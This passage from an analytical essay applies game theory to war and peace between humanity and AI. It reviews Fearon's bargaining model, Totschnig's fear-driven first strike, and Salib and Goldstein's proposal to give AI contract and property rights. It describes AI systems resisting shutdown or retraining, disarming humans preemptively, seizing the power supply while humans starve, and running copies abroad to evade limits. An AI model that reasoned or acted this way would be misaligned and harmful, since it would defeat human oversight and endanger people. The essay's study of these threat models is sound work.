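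People could ask for more if they could make war more damaging to the AI, for example by threatening to destroy the factories that make its chips. If that raised its losses from 0.001 to 0.2, people could get up to 21%. The threat works only while people can carry it out, and an AI that knows about it has a reason to disarm them first.

### Attacking out of fear

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the best-known writers on AI risk have overlooked the possibility that an AI could come to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. These writers worry instead about an AI that carries out its assignment in a way nobody foresaw. If each side can destroy the other, attempts to control the AI could cause the war they were meant to prevent.

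Fearon's model shows when such a fear could be decisive. Suppose the AI wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first but only 0.4 if humans do, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The AI could expect 0.6 from striking first and humans could expect 0.5, so they would need 1.1 between them to leave each other alone, but there is only 1 to divide. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a shoot-out, but would each shoot the other in the back given the chance.

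He doubts that states have often been in such an extreme position. Even the European powers of 1914, who believed strongly in attacking first, had been at peace for years with the same weapons. But an AI could copy itself onto other computers, or its owners could cut its power, much faster than an army can mobilise, so the advantage of going first might be larger.

Control also reduces an AI's chance of winning, so Totschnig has to weigh that effect against the fear that control causes. A securely contained AI might feel threatened but still have nothing to gain from attacking. The argument applies best to controls that are threatening but unreliable, because they give an AI both a reason to attack and a fair chance of success.

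### Contracts, property and lawsuits for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing the incentives through law. An AI is currently its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would side with the company if the AI resisted. The company would benefit from the replacement, but everyone would share the risk that the AI fights back.

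They model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an attacker. So both attack and each gets 1,000, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

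Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects its owners to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help, but only if there is enough to share. Suppose humans go on exploiting the AI but treat it better. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer this to rebellion, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer it to leaving the AI alone. There is enough for both if a one-sided attack yields 5,000, but not if it yields 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since it leaves them with less and creates no new wealth.

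Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs rights that make both sides richer. An AI that could sign contracts might design a vaccine in return for computing time. It would also need the right to own property, or someone could take its earnings, and the right to sue for harm, or customers could back their offers with threats. Courts can enforce small contracts, but not a contract against exterminating the other side, because no court would be left to punish the winner. The gains from small contracts add up. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking.

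Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting here and write that including it would just mean that peace took more trades to pay off, which isn't generally true. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, because the parties are impatient or the relationship might end, then even an endless series is worth only 3,000 and attacking remains better. They also assume that the winner of a war earns nothing afterwards. If the winner could earn 2 per round alone, peace would need 5,000 rounds to catch up, and if the winner could earn 3, peace would never catch up. For peace to pay off, the trade has to be large compared with what a war would bring, as well as long-lasting.

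Even when it is, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. If the AI expects an attack, its best reply is still to attack. How much trust peace requires depends on what peace is worth. If long-run trade is worth *V* to each side, a side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other will do so with a probability above

1,000 / (*V* − 4,000)

This is about 17% when *V* is 10,000, 50% at 6,000, and 99.9% at 5,001. When trade is only slightly better than conquest, even a little of the fear that Totschnig describes is enough to start a war.

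Fearon thought it farfetched that two states would fail to make peace if coordination were the only problem, because they could talk. Salib and Goldstein are less confident that humans and AI would manage it, and would grant AI rights while it is still weak. People would be giving up something they could easily have kept, which would make their good intentions more believable.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other, which have less religious conflict today, and an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in both cases had roughly similar abilities and expected to go on living near each other, so these findings are much weaker evidence about a partner that can outgrow its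 need for the other side.

### Objections to the proposal

The game has only two players, whereas real agreements would involve many companies, states and AI systems. Salib and Goldstein answer that copies of one AI with identical goals might act as a single player. If several independent lineages existed, all of them would have to keep the peace. With ten, each 95% likely to do so, the chance that none attacks is only 60%. But a lone attacker would be weaker than all ten together, and the other nine might help stop it if a war would ruin their business.

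Large differences in power are a more basic problem. Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme fails if AI could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade. They think AI would have to become extraordinarily powerful before both were true, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who prepares tax returns faster than her accountant still hires the accountant, since her own time is worth more in court. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips and trying to find as many prime numbers as possible might need an hour of chip time worth $1,000 to repair a server. It would gain by paying a person anything less than that to do the job.

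But the person also has to eat and keep warm. If the energy this takes is worth $1,200 to the AI, the AI would do better without the person. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and say that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. Comparative advantage shows that trading with people is better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they have, or that people will earn enough to live on.

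Rights could also make AI powerful sooner, because an AI that earns money can buy computing power, influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that there would be a war without rights anyway, so at worst rights only postpone it. But people might have no chance of winning the later war. The two-period example suggests another danger. If rights raise the AI's later chance of victory from 0.7 to 0.9, the rights themselves give people a reason to fight now.

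Salib and Goldstein would grant AI some rights by the time it first becomes a serious threat, whereas Hendrycks would wait several decades. They share part of his concern about losing control, though, and would deny AI the rights to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private. Its other rights would depend on disclosure and on not building up the means to harm people. These exceptions are as important to the proposal as the rights, because they let humans keep control over which AIs are copied and how they are improved. But they would be hard to enforce, because an AI with a bank account could pay a company in a country with looser laws to run copies of it.
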